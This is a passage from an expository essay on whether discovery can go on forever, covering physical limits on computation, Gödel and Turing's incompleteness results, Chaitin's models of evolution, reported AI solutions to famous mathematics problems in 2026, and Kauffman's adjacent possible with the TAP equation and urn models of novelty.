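Physics also limits speed. Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that no computer, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass. A computer can represent information with at most the energy in its mass, given by E = mc², and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how finely it can distinguish energy levels in a given time. At this rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about 10^93 bits. The same computer would need about 16 billion years, slightly longer than the universe has existed, to write out every state of a 300-cell row at 300 bits each, and about a thousand times longer for a 310-cell row.

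A third limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. A computer can in principle avoid releasing this heat by never erasing anything, but then its memory fills up. The minimum energy per erasure is proportional to temperature, so a very cold computer could erase more bits with the same energy.

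In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied limits on computing speed and memory to all the matter within our cosmic horizon. If that matter had worked as a computer since the Big Bang, it could have performed about 10^120 elementary operations on 10^90 bits. Including gravity might raise the memory to 10^120 bits, though Lloyd notes that a proper calculation requires a quantum theory of gravity. He estimated, deliberately generously, that all human-made computers up to about 2001 had performed on the order of 10^31 operations.

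A row of 400 cells has 2.6 × 10^120 states, so even this computer couldn't have stepped through all of them. But Lloyd's figure covers only the past. In his model, the number of possible operations grows with the square of the universe's age, because more matter keeps coming into view. The figure doesn't settle whether computation has to end.

### Could thought continue forever?

In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) argued that a finite store of energy could sustain infinitely many thoughts. He considered a universe that expands and cools forever, and assumed that consciousness depends on structure and not on flesh and blood, so living things could move to colder and colder bodies. By his scaling hypothesis, a creature at half the temperature thinks half as fast but uses only a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy. If the energy per thought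 keeps falling, the total for infinitely many thoughts may stay finite, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1.

Waste heat is a problem for this plan, because halving a creature's temperature cuts the heat it produces to a quarter but cuts the heat it can radiate into space to an eighth. Below a certain temperature, a creature that is always awake produces more heat than it can radiate. Dyson's solution was for life to hibernate, staying awake for a shrinking fraction of the time but radiating heat all the time. In his example, the total number of moments experienced doubles each time the universe becomes 16 times older, so it grows ever more slowly but without limit. To survive forever, a society as complex as present-day humanity would need about as much energy as the sun radiates in eight hours.

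Dyson saw that endless time wouldn't be enough without endless memory. An immortal society with finite memory would have to erase the records of its own origins to make room for new experience. The number of atoms limits digital memory, so he suggested analog memory, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars move apart, the angle can be measured to more digits. The capacity grows only with the logarithm of time, so permanent new knowledge would be very slow to acquire, but still possible.

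Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, rejected almost every part of this. Their most damaging objection rests on evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If a constant energy of empty space drives the acceleration, space keeps a faint background radiation at a fixed temperature, roughly 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero. No creature can get colder than this without using energy for refrigeration, so the energy needed for each thought stops falling, and a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. Distant matter also moves permanently out of reach. In a little over two trillion years, everything outside our supercluster of galaxies would in effect be invisible.

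They argued that Dyson's plan fails even if the universe's expansion doesn't accelerate. By their calculation, a civilization can collect only a finite amount of energy and information in any expanding universe. A hibernating society needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it. Computing without erasing wouldn't help either, because a finite memory fills up. A computer that only reshuffles its existing contents could perhaps run forever, but the recurrence argument applies to thought too, because finite information allows only finitely many different computations.

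Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, replied that both sides could be right. A digital computer of fixed size has separate energy levels, and when the temperature falls far below the gap between them, it freezes and stops computing. Dyson instead imagined a living cloud of dust grains that expands as it cools. The number of quantum states available to each grain grows with the size of the cloud, so the cloud has neither a fixed energy gap nor a fixed limit on memory.

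On this narrower point Dyson has a good case. The Bekenstein bound rises with the radius, so a fixed amount of energy doesn't imply a fixed number of states if the system can spread out. According to *Scientific Eschatology*, Dyson's memory needs entropy with no finite upper limit. But an expanding cloud would still need the background to keep cooling. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson himself as concluding that the scheme doesn't work if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. *Universal Limits on Computation* finds that an observer in an accelerating universe can process only a finite amount of information in the future, about as much as Lloyd's figure for the past.

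Present evidence therefore suggests, but does not prove, that thought has a finite future. If the acceleration faded, the argument about analog life would matter again. Krauss and Starkman also allow that a civilization might one day send information into new "baby universes", though they consider this far more speculative than the rest. Even in a finite future, they estimate, the available energy could support life with a metabolism like ours for more than 10^50 years, if matter itself lasts that long.

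### Infinite, or too large to exhaust

If Krauss and Starkman are right, no physical process can produce infinitely many different things. Strictly speaking, evolution and science would then not be open-ended under the definition of Sigaud and colleagues, which requires something new after every point in time, or under the infinite version of the definition by Hughes and colleagues. Anyone who claims that discovery will never end has to argue that the physical world allows unlimited memory and computation. Claims about only the space of possibilities, such as those based on undecidable questions in mathematics, don't depend on that.

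Most claims about the future of discovery require only a large enough supply of possibilities, not an infinite one. For example, science needn't run out of possible ideas in the next billion years if there are more possibilities than anyone could try in that time, and even very small objects provide that many. There are more strings of 84 letters and spaces, the length of a short sentence, than the 10^120 operations in Lloyd's estimate. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 squares has about 10^3000 possible patterns. López-Díaz and colleagues call the biosphere "effectively open-ended" in this sense, since it is finite but shows no clear sign of having used up its combinations. Claims about how much a superintelligence could find also require only a large enough supply, although physical limits still restrict how fast it could search.

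Even simple systems have this many possible states, so the number is weak evidence that a system can keep producing new things. Almost all of those pictures look like static, and almost all of the strings are gibberish. A system can also stall long before it runs out of states, as Tierra did.

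## Does mathematics ever run out of things to discover?

Mathematics is the clearest case of an unlimited supply of discoveries, because there is a proof. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, which are statements they accept without proof. In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved that no fixed set of axioms that anyone could write down or program is enough to derive every truth about the whole numbers. This is much stronger than showing that there are infinitely many truths, which simple sums already do (1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, and so on).

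### Why no set of axioms is enough

Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which J. Barkley Rosser strengthened in 1936, applies to any set of axioms that is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and is simple enough for a computer program to list. Every such set leaves some statement about whole numbers that it neither proves nor disproves. Without the listing condition, someone could make every true statement an axiom and leave nothing out, but then nobody could check whether a given statement was an axiom.

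Turing's halting problem is the easiest way to see why. Some programs eventually stop and others run forever, and in 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell which is which in every case. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program halts when given its own text as input. The second program runs forever if the answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. Given its own text, it would halt if and only if it doesn't halt, so the checker can't exist.

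Now suppose a set of axioms proved only true statements and settled whether each program halts. A computer could then check any program by going through all possible proofs in order of length until it reached the one that settled the question. No such checker can exist, so some program must run forever without the axioms being able to prove that it does. Mathematicians can add this fact as a new axiom, but the same argument then applies to the enlarged set.

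The busy beaver function, BB(n), is the longest time that any program of at most n bits runs before halting, excluding programs that never halt. Anyone who knew BB(n) could solve the halting problem for all programs of that size by running each for BB(n) steps, because any program still running after that would never halt. Since no program can solve the halting problem in general, none can compute the function, and any set of true axioms that a program can list can prove only finitely many of its values.

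A popular version of the function counts the states of a Turing machine, a very simple kind of computer, instead of bits. The longest run is 107 steps for machines with four states and 47,176,870 for machines with five, a value that a group of mostly amateur researchers proved in 2024. For six states it is larger than a tower of fifteen tens, each the exponent of the one below. Programmers have built a machine with fewer than 750 states that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZFC can't prove this, because by Gödel's second theorem no such set of axioms can prove its own consistency. ZFC therefore can't prove the busy beaver value for machines of that size.

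### Are the endless truths interesting?

The computer scientist Gregory Chaitin found a very compact source of such truths in the number Ω, the probability that a program halts if coin tosses determine its bits. The first n binary digits of Ω are enough, in principle, to solve the halting problem for every program of up to n bits. In *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity*, Chaitin (2010) explains that a set of axioms can determine n digits only if the program that lists its theorems is about n bits long. Each further digit requires about one more bit of axioms, so the supply of new truths is endless. But the digits look like coin tosses, and no digit helps to predict the next.

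Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, makes this precise. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because any program that prints it must contain nearly the whole record. Most strings are like this, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Noise therefore has the highest complexity, even though it has no pattern to learn.

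Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of open-endedness because a program that merely prints every string in order keeps producing strings more complex than any before. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018) point this out in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*. They instead use three measures that give low values to both noise and simple repetition: sophistication, its variant coarse sophistication, and a form of logical depth.

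An object's shortest description can be divided into a program, which captures the object's structure, and the data the program needs, which have no structure left. Sophistication is the length of the program alone. For a table of planetary positions, the program would contain the laws of motion, and the data would contain the starting positions and measurement errors. For coin tosses, the program is just "print the following", so the sophistication is close to zero. Coarse sophistication is similar, but adds a penalty for every bit by which the program and data together exceed the shortest description.

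The physicist Charles Bennett defined an object's logical depth as the time it takes to compute the object from a nearly shortest description. A sequence of coin tosses is shallow because its description just lists the tosses. A table of the best move in every chess position would be deep, because the rules fit on a page but computing the table from them would take an enormous amount of time. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues use a version that measures this time on the scale of the busy beaver function.

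### Why strong open-endedness requires undecidability

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues call a system strongly open-ended if its complexity, by such a measure, keeps reaching new heights and never falls back significantly. They consider a system that computes its states by a fixed rule and never repeats one, in an environment that may also change. The system counts as adapted at a given moment if a short program can work out the environment from the system's state. An organism whose genes, together with the laws of biochemistry, lead it to the food on a grid is adapted in this sense. If the system is adapted infinitely often, the argument goes as follows:

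1. Assume that some program can list the adapted moments, so that for any number i it returns the time of the i-th one.
2. The i-th adapted state then has a short description, which consists of the number i and some fixed information: the system's rule, its starting state, the rule of the environment and the listing program.
3. Most numbers i are incompressible. For these, i is noise, and all of the structure must be in the fixed part.
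4. The sophistication of these states can therefore exceed a fixed level only by a term of the order of log log i. If i has a thousand binary digits, log log i is only about 10.

The system's complexity thus keeps returning to almost the same level however long it runs, so the system isn't strongly open-ended. This means no program can list the adapted moments of a strongly open-ended system, or even an infinite selection of them. Even someone with a complete description of such a system and its environment couldn't predict in general when or how it would adapt. In a decidable system, where a program can make these predictions, complex states may well occur, but complexity can't keep growing steadily.

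The proof assumes infinitely many possible states, as Hernández-Orozco and colleagues make clear. A deterministic system with finitely many states eventually enters a loop, so a program could list its adapted moments by running it once around the loop. The theorem is therefore about idealized systems, and it applies to the biosphere only if the biosphere could in principle grow forever. It also shows only that undecidability is necessary for open-endedness, not that it is sufficient, since many undecidable systems do nothing interesting.

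The choice of measures matters too. On the busy beaver scale, even the chess table is shallow, because some quite short programs run far longer than any chess computation before they halt. A program that worked out perfect play on ever larger boards would be decidable, yet many people would say that its results kept gaining structure. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that their limit holds for every adequate measure, but they haven't proved it for Bennett's original logical depth, and they acknowledge that one of his methods for generating deep strings challenges the conjecture. The theorem holds for the measures they chose, but it doesn't rule out a decidable system that is open-ended in a weaker and still valuable sense.

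López-Díaz and colleagues took up the idea in December 2025 with their random Boolean networks, reasoning that if undecidability is necessary, related mechanisms might help real systems sustain novelty. They tried occasional switches between sets of rules, rules that contradict themselves, and "modal" rules, under which a node may turn on only if all of certain other nodes are on, or if at least one of them is. When all nodes updated together, switching rule sets worked best in sparsely connected networks and modal rules worked best in densely connected ones. When nodes updated in random groups and their numbers of connections varied widely, the advantage of switching almost disappeared. Random changes to individual rules did badly throughout.

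These results are useful to anyone who designs such a network, but they don't test the theorem, because every question about the long-run behavior of a network with 100 on-off nodes is decidable in principle. López-Díaz and colleagues also show that their score must shrink to zero for any fixed, finite set of states if the run is long enough. They compared different ways of adding randomness and dependence on context, which they describe as "undecidability-adjacent".

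### Chaitin's evolving programs

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues adapt Chaitin's model of evolution as an example of a strongly open-ended system. In Chaitin's model, an organism is a program that outputs a whole number, and larger numbers mean higher fitness. This task never becomes routine, because the largest number that a program of N bits can output, another version of BB(N), grows faster than any function a program can compute. A mutation is also a program, which takes the organism as input and returns a new one. A mutation of n bits has a probability of 2^−n, and the new organism replaces the old one if it outputs a larger number.

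Chaitin compared three ways of reaching a fitness of BB(N). The table shows roughly how the number of attempted mutations grows, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| N | Exhaustive search (2^N) | Cumulative evolution (N²) | Direct design (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 10 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 900 | 30 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 10,000 | 100 |

Exhaustive search is slow because one lucky mutation has to produce the whole answer. Real evolution can't have worked like that. Chaitin notes that there are 4 to the power of 3 billion sequences as long as the human genome, and life has had only about 4 billion years to search them.

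The faster methods use organisms that contain a slightly low estimate of Ω. A better estimate lets the organism produce a larger number. Mutation number k adds 1/2^k to the estimate. If the result is still below Ω, the new organism is fitter. If it is above Ω, the new organism never halts, so the mutation fails. A designer applies the mutations in order, adding a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and has N correct binary digits after N attempts. Random evolution tries the same mutations in no particular order, but failures do no harm, and the wait for mutation k is on average only a little more than proportional to k. Getting N digits right therefore takes roughly N² attempts.

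The comparison shows how much a search gains by building on what it has already found. But the model relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, to reject mutations and organisms that would run forever. Chaitin himself attributes the model's creativity to the oracle, which supplies at most one bit with each use. No physical process has access to such a device. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues suggest that extinction plays a similar part in nature, since it reveals when an organism has failed. Extinction is a much weaker signal, though, because a species that is still alive may fail later.

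According to *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021), Felipe Abrahão later proved a similar result for programs with a time limit, which reach n bits of complexity after about n²(log n)² mutations. A time limit removes the need to know whether a program would ever halt. But the complexity is then relative to that limit, so the programs no longer evolve towards an uncomputable target.

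Chaitin also saw that the organisms in this model don't grow more intricate, since the program stays the same and only the digits of its estimate change. So he built a second model in which organisms are programs in a simple language of nested loops, and fitness is how fast the function they compute grows. He proved that the depth of nesting increases without limit. But the proof depends on a single mutation that measures the current depth and adds a level, which looks more like counting than invention. Chaitin called the theory "at best" a sketch of a possible direction.

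### Does Gödel's theorem make physics inexhaustible?

Freeman Dyson came to believe that physics is as inexhaustible as mathematics. He had only hoped so in *Time without end*, but in 2004 he argued in *The New York Review of Books* that physics must be inexhaustible. The laws of physics, he wrote, are a finite set of rules that include the rules for doing mathematics, so Gödel's theorem applies to them. Stephen Hawking had reached a similar conclusion in a 2002 lecture, *Gödel and the End of Physics*. He had once expected physicists to find a final theory but now doubted it, partly because physicists and their theories are part of the universe they describe. A physical theory therefore refers to itself, as the unprovable sentence in Gödel's proof does.

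The logician Solomon Feferman replied to Dyson in the same magazine that if physicists wrote their laws as a set of axioms that included arithmetic, the axioms would leave some statements of arithmetic unsettled but could still include every law of physics. In *Gödel's Theorem* (2005), a book about misuses of the theorem, Torkel Franzén likewise wrote that the theorem has no bearing on whether the equations of physics completely describe the physical world.

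The Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbors they have, shows that both sides are partly right. Its complete rules fit into two sentences, yet no program can determine, for every starting pattern on an unlimited grid, whether it will eventually die out. Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved a similar result in physics in 2015. They showed that no general method can determine whether a quantum material, modeled as an infinite lattice, needs a minimum amount of energy to leave its lowest-energy state.

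So Feferman and Franzén are right that physicists might one day have all the fundamental laws. Dyson would still be right that no fixed method could work out all of their consequences, if it is fair to idealize a physical system as infinite. For a finite system, a large enough computer could work them all out. Hawking's argument from self-reference is weaker, because a theory can describe the people who invented it without containing a sentence like Gödel's.

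### What happens when AI solves the famous problems?

None of these theorems guarantees that the questions mathematicians care about will never run out. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On October 6, the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model.

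Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, was more than 160 years old. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge also proved a broader version of the hypothesis, according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026).

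On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample found by Claude. The problem is whether every operator of a certain kind, a rule that transforms the points of an infinite-dimensional space, maps some smaller part of that space into itself.

Famous problems are becoming scarcer. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, recalls that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and that mathematicians had solved only one by the start of 2026. Four now remain unsolved. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether the whole discipline is about to be "solved", as many people say of chess and Go. Chess has finitely many positions, so a complete table of best moves is possible in principle. Mathematics can't be solved in this sense, because Turing's theorem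 implies that no program, and so no AI system, can settle every mathematical question. But the list of questions that people have thought worth asking is finite at any given time, and Gödel's and Turing's results don't rule out a machine settling most of them.

The mathematician Terence Tao warns that this stock of good problems is now being "mined in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Even a rumor that somebody is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has time to develop.

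A solution can also create new questions. Once mathematicians know that some operators have no invariant subspace, they can ask which ones do and what sets the others apart. A five-page counterexample is a good place to start, because people can read it and vary it. The Riemann proof is much harder to read. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it unreadable, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

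The proof is novel to human mathematicians but hardly learnable yet, in the terms Hughes and colleagues use. It settles the Riemann hypothesis, so every theorem that assumed the hypothesis now holds unconditionally, but it gives people few ideas for the next problem. McBurnett also quotes a lecture in which Tao urged mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". If they manage this for the Riemann hypothesis, the proof could become a stepping stone to further discoveries. Other AI systems might also learn from it without waiting for a readable version.

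OpenAI's October release is weaker evidence about the supply of problems than its size suggests. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems it received, leaving more than 3,600 without progress. More importantly, OpenAI supplied the problems, so the release shows how well a model can answer questions, not whether it can find good ones. A single person can supply problems that occupy others for decades. Quanta Magazine describes how Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed problems in papers and letters to mathematicians around the world and offered prizes from $10 to several thousand dollars. People and AI models are still working through his problems.

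Mathematicians disagree about what comes next, mostly about their own role in it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, finds the tone of the community's responses "generally positive and encouraging". Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026) reports on a meeting where Ben Green saw the potential for a golden age but also a threat to much of what mathematicians value. Bessis (2026), in *Beyond the theorem economy*, doesn't think the game is over but believes that something huge has ended. Months earlier, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis had cited the geometer William Thurston's view that mathematics produces understanding, not theorems by themselves.

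If Thurston was right, even a machine that settled every famous problem would leave a great deal to do. But the supply of good questions also depends on how mathematicians behave. Tao fears that they will stop sharing promising directions to keep others from using AI to get there first. Good problems could then become scarce even though mathematics can't run out.

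## Can all the possibilities be listed in advance?

Mathematicians can write down axioms and rules first and then look for theorems. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, argues that life and technology offer no such starting point. He calls everything one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". Each new thing brings further things within reach, and he thinks nobody could list them all beforehand, because nobody can foresee what uses things will have.

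### Swim bladders and screwdrivers

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, give the example of the swim bladder, a sac that lets a fish hover. By their account, it evolved from the lungs of lungfish after water got into some of them. Once fish had swim bladders, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live inside one. Natural selection had favored the bladder because it helped fish hover, not because it could house worms. Longo and colleagues call this relation enablement because the bladder makes the worm's way of life possible but doesn't cause any worm to adopt it.

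Longo and colleagues contrast evolution with physics. A physicist who studies billiard balls starts with the phase space, which is the set of all positions and momenta the balls could have. The laws of motion then determine one path through it. Longo and colleagues argue that a biologist can't define a phase space in advance, because the variables that matter appear only as evolution goes on. Hearing, for example, became one of these variables after jaw bones had turned into the bones of the middle ear. They say no one could name every part of the human body that might take on a new function in the next three million years, and conclude that no law determines the course of evolution the way Newton's laws determine the path of a billiard ball.

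In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) make the same argument about a screwdriver. You can use it to turn a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door shut or scrape putty off a window. You can also tie it to a stick, spear fish with it, and rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. Psychologists call such possible uses affordances. Kauffman and Roli call the number of uses "indefinite" because it is no specific number and they see no way to know whether it is infinite. Nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection in 1265, and we don't know what people will do with one in a thousand years. You also can't deduce one use from another. For example, the fact that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't imply that its corners can crack coconuts. They conclude that the uses of a thing don't form a set in the mathematical sense, so no mathematics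 based on set theory can model how new uses arise.

### Listing things and recognizing them

The obvious objection is that physical things are easy to list, at least in principle. A protein 200 amino acids long, for example, has one of 20 amino acids at each position, which gives 20^200, or about 10^260, possible proteins. A few lines of code can define this whole list, even though the universe will never make every protein on it. If each of the universe's roughly 10^80 particles made a new protein every 10^−43 seconds, the shortest meaningful time in physics, making them all would take about 10^120 times the present age of the universe. (Kauffman and Roli give 10^37, but their own figures imply the larger number.)

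If the Bekenstein bound is right, everything else can be listed too, because a bounded region with limited energy has only finitely many distinguishable states. A program could in principle list every arrangement of matter in a room, and every sequence of arrangements over a million years. That list would include spearing a fish with a screwdriver, since that is a physical event.

Kauffman and Roli consider a similar objection and reply that what matters is which arrangements of atoms are hearts or spears, and such a list doesn't show this. Biologists can explain a heart once they have seen one at work, but they couldn't have picked it out of the list beforehand. Asked about Laplace's imaginary intellect, which knows the position of every particle and computes the future, they answer that they are "clearly referring to human impossibility". This is a large concession, because it makes their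 argument about what people can know, not about what is possible.

Even descriptions of uses can be listed in advance, although recognizing a use on the list is difficult. A machine that printed every possible book would eventually print every use that anyone will ever describe in English, and it could have printed "short an electrical connection with a screwdriver" in 1265. Kauffman and Roli would say that the words had no meaning then. They compare the problem to Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, where only a reader's experience separates a book from random letters.

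Kauffman and Roli's claim about set theory goes too far. Turing's theorem implies that no program can list all the programs that run forever, yet those programs still form a set. A better argument would be that "use" is vague in a way that "runs forever" is not, but mathematicians have tools for vagueness too. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) defines affordances as relations between an actor, an object and an environment. It uses rough sets, which handle unclear boundaries by separating what certainly belongs from what possibly does. But this method starts from a table of known objects and properties, so it describes only the uses that exist at a given time. Kauffman and Roli accept that mathematics can describe those.

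They also argue that deduction can't yield anything new, because a theorem contains only what was already in the axioms. This is true in one sense, but fixed rules can still have consequences that no general method can foresee, as the Game of Life shows. Unforeseeable novelty therefore doesn't require a world without laws. Kauffman's argument gives good reason to doubt that anyone can specify all future inventions or adaptations in a useful form. It doesn't show that their number is unlimited, since an indefinite number may still be finite.

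### An equation for combinations

Kauffman has also helped to develop the TAP equation, named after the "theory of the adjacent possible", for how many new things appear, whatever they are. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) used it in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* to explain the Industrial Revolution as the result of people combining and modifying earlier goods. The equation seems to conflict with the claim in Kauffman's paper with Roli that no combinatorics applies to new uses. A defender could answer that you can count things without foreseeing what they will be.

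Suppose that M kinds of things exist. People can modify any one of them, or combine any two, any three, and so on. If C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of M, and a_i is the fraction of those combinations that succeed, then:

M at the next step = M + a_1 C(M, 1) + a_2 C(M, 2) + ... + a_M C(M, M)

Larger combinations are harder to get right, so a_i gets smaller as i increases. A simple choice is a_i = a^i, with a below 1. The number of new things per step is then (1 + a)^M − 1. The power is a product of M factors of (1 + a), one for each thing. Choosing the 1 from a factor leaves that thing out, and choosing the a includes it, so each combination of i things appears once in the expanded product, with weight a^i. Subtracting 1 removes the empty combination.

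For a = 0.1, a step adds about 1.6 things when M is 10 and about 116 when M is 50. A run that starts with 10 things goes like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Things | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 67 | 666 | 4 × 10^27 |

With a smaller a, the slow stretch lasts much longer. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, studied a version in which new things appear one at a time, at random moments. With 10 things at the start and a = 0.01, the number becomes infinite after about 242 units of time on average. This is possible because the waits between new things shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. By their formula, it takes about 195 units to get from 10 things to 100, another 47 to reach 1,000, and only 0.005 to go from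 1,000 to infinity.

Steel and colleagues see the same shape in the history of tools. They estimate that our ancestors had perhaps a dozen kinds 2.6 million years ago, several hundred by the late Stone Age and thousands in Mesopotamia, and that people today have billions. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) adds that the equation roughly fits the growing complexity of molecules and of living species. But a rough fit is weak evidence for the equation, because many equations produce a long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise.

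### What the equation leaves out

Some omissions matter less than you might expect. For example, the equation counts the same combination again at every step. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) removes these duplicates in the version where every combination of two or more things succeeds, and the growth is still explosive. Starting from two things, the totals are 2, 3, 7, 127 and about 10^38 with duplicates, and 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10^17 without them. Letting things go extinct delays the explosion for long only within a narrow range of extinction rates. In one of the paper's examples, the explosion came after 85 steps with no extinction and after 94 when 0.1% of things disappeared at each step. When 1% disappeared, everything died out.

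A more serious gap is that the model leaves out the work of inventing. Someone has to think of each combination, build it and test it, and no population could test 10^27 things in one step. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which the number of inventors limits growth, but leave it for later. The equation also doesn't account for whether a new thing is worth having.

In *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, the economist Arthur Diamond (2026) calls the model an exercise in curve-fitting. In a 2023 version, each plausible combination has a 0.0006 chance of success per period, and combinations of more than four things never succeed, although even a pencil has five basic parts. Diamond objects that the modelers chose such values to get the right curve. He adds that a model without inventors, entrepreneurs or institutions can't explain why the Industrial Revolution began in England. The curve's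 general shape doesn't depend on these particular values, but its timing does, and an explanation of the Industrial Revolution has to account for the timing.

Patents are a more direct test. In *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) examined US patents since 1800 and the codes that classify their technologies. The number of patents grew exponentially, which is much slower than the explosive growth the equation predicts, and the number of codes grew only linearly until 1980. They can still fit the data by treating patents as combinations of codes, but new patents then don't add to the stock of codes, so the feedback that causes the explosion is missing.

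They also warn against using such curves to predict a date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated world population growth and calculated that the population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. According to Bellina and colleagues, the same method would have put the date 300 years ahead in Charlemagne's time and 30 years ahead in Napoleon's.

### Drawing new colors from an urn

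*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) models the adjacent possible with an urn of colored balls. At each step, you draw a ball at random, record its color, and put it back with ρ extra balls of the same color. If you have never drawn that color before, you also add ν + 1 balls of different colors, all new to the urn. The urn represents the space of possibilities, and the record represents what has actually happened.

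New colors never run out, but if ρ is larger than ν, they turn up less and less often, because copies of old colors crowd the urn. The number of colors drawn so far then grows roughly as the number of draws raised to the power ν/ρ. With ρ = 4 and ν = 2, for instance, seeing ten times as many colors takes 100 times as many draws. This result depends on the extra colors. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares the model with an older urn in which one novelty doesn't lead to others, and the number of colors grows only as the logarithm of the number of draws.

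This kind of growth is called Heaps' law, and Tria and colleagues found it in records of what people read, hear and do online. The last column shows what their exponents imply.

| Record | What counts as a novelty | Exponent | Increase in novelties when the record is 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts from Project Gutenberg | A word's first appearance | 0.45 | 2.8 times |
| Last.fm, by artist | A listener's first time with an artist | 0.56 | 3.6 times |
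| Last.fm, by song | A listener's first time with a song | 0.68 | 4.8 times |
| Wikipedia | A contributor's first edit of a page | 0.77 | 5.9 times |
| del.icio.us | A new tag, or a user's first use of one | 0.78 | 6.0 times |

These exponents alone don't show that one novelty leads to another. Tria and colleagues point out that Heaps' law also appears if you draw words at random from a fixed vocabulary in which a few words are common and most are rare. So they looked for clusters, and found that songs by the same writer came closer together in the listening records than in randomly shuffled copies. They reproduced this clustering with a version of the urn in which drawing a color makes related colors more likely to come next.

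Clustering is evidence against purely random draws, but a listener in the mood for one songwriter for a week would produce it too. The data also consist mostly of words and songs that were new to a particular text or listener but already existed in the language or catalog. The study is therefore better evidence of how people explore an existing space than of whether that space grows. Tria and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure the adjacent possible only indirectly.

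The urn and the TAP equation both start from the adjacent possible but make opposite predictions about the pace of discovery. In the equation, people try every combination at every step, so novelty grows explosively. In the urn, they do one thing at a time and often repeat themselves, so novelty slows down but never stops. The adjacent possible alone doesn't determine the pace, which depends on how much of it people can try.

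### Three kinds of novelty

In both models, a new thing is just one more item or one more color. Researchers in artificial life distinguish this from deeper changes. Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues proposed three levels in 2016, called variation, innovation and emergence, and Tim Taylor later drew a similar distinction between exploratory, expansive and transformational novelty. Imagine a biologist who describes fish by their length and by the shape of each of up to six fins:

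- Exploratory novelty stays within the existing space, like a fish with a new combination of length and fin shapes.
- Expansive novelty enlarges the space with more of the same kind of thing. A fish with eight fins needs extra entries, but the biologist already knows what a fin is.
- Transformational novelty changes the terms of the description. After the first swim bladder, the biologist needs a concept of buoyancy control that the old description lacked.

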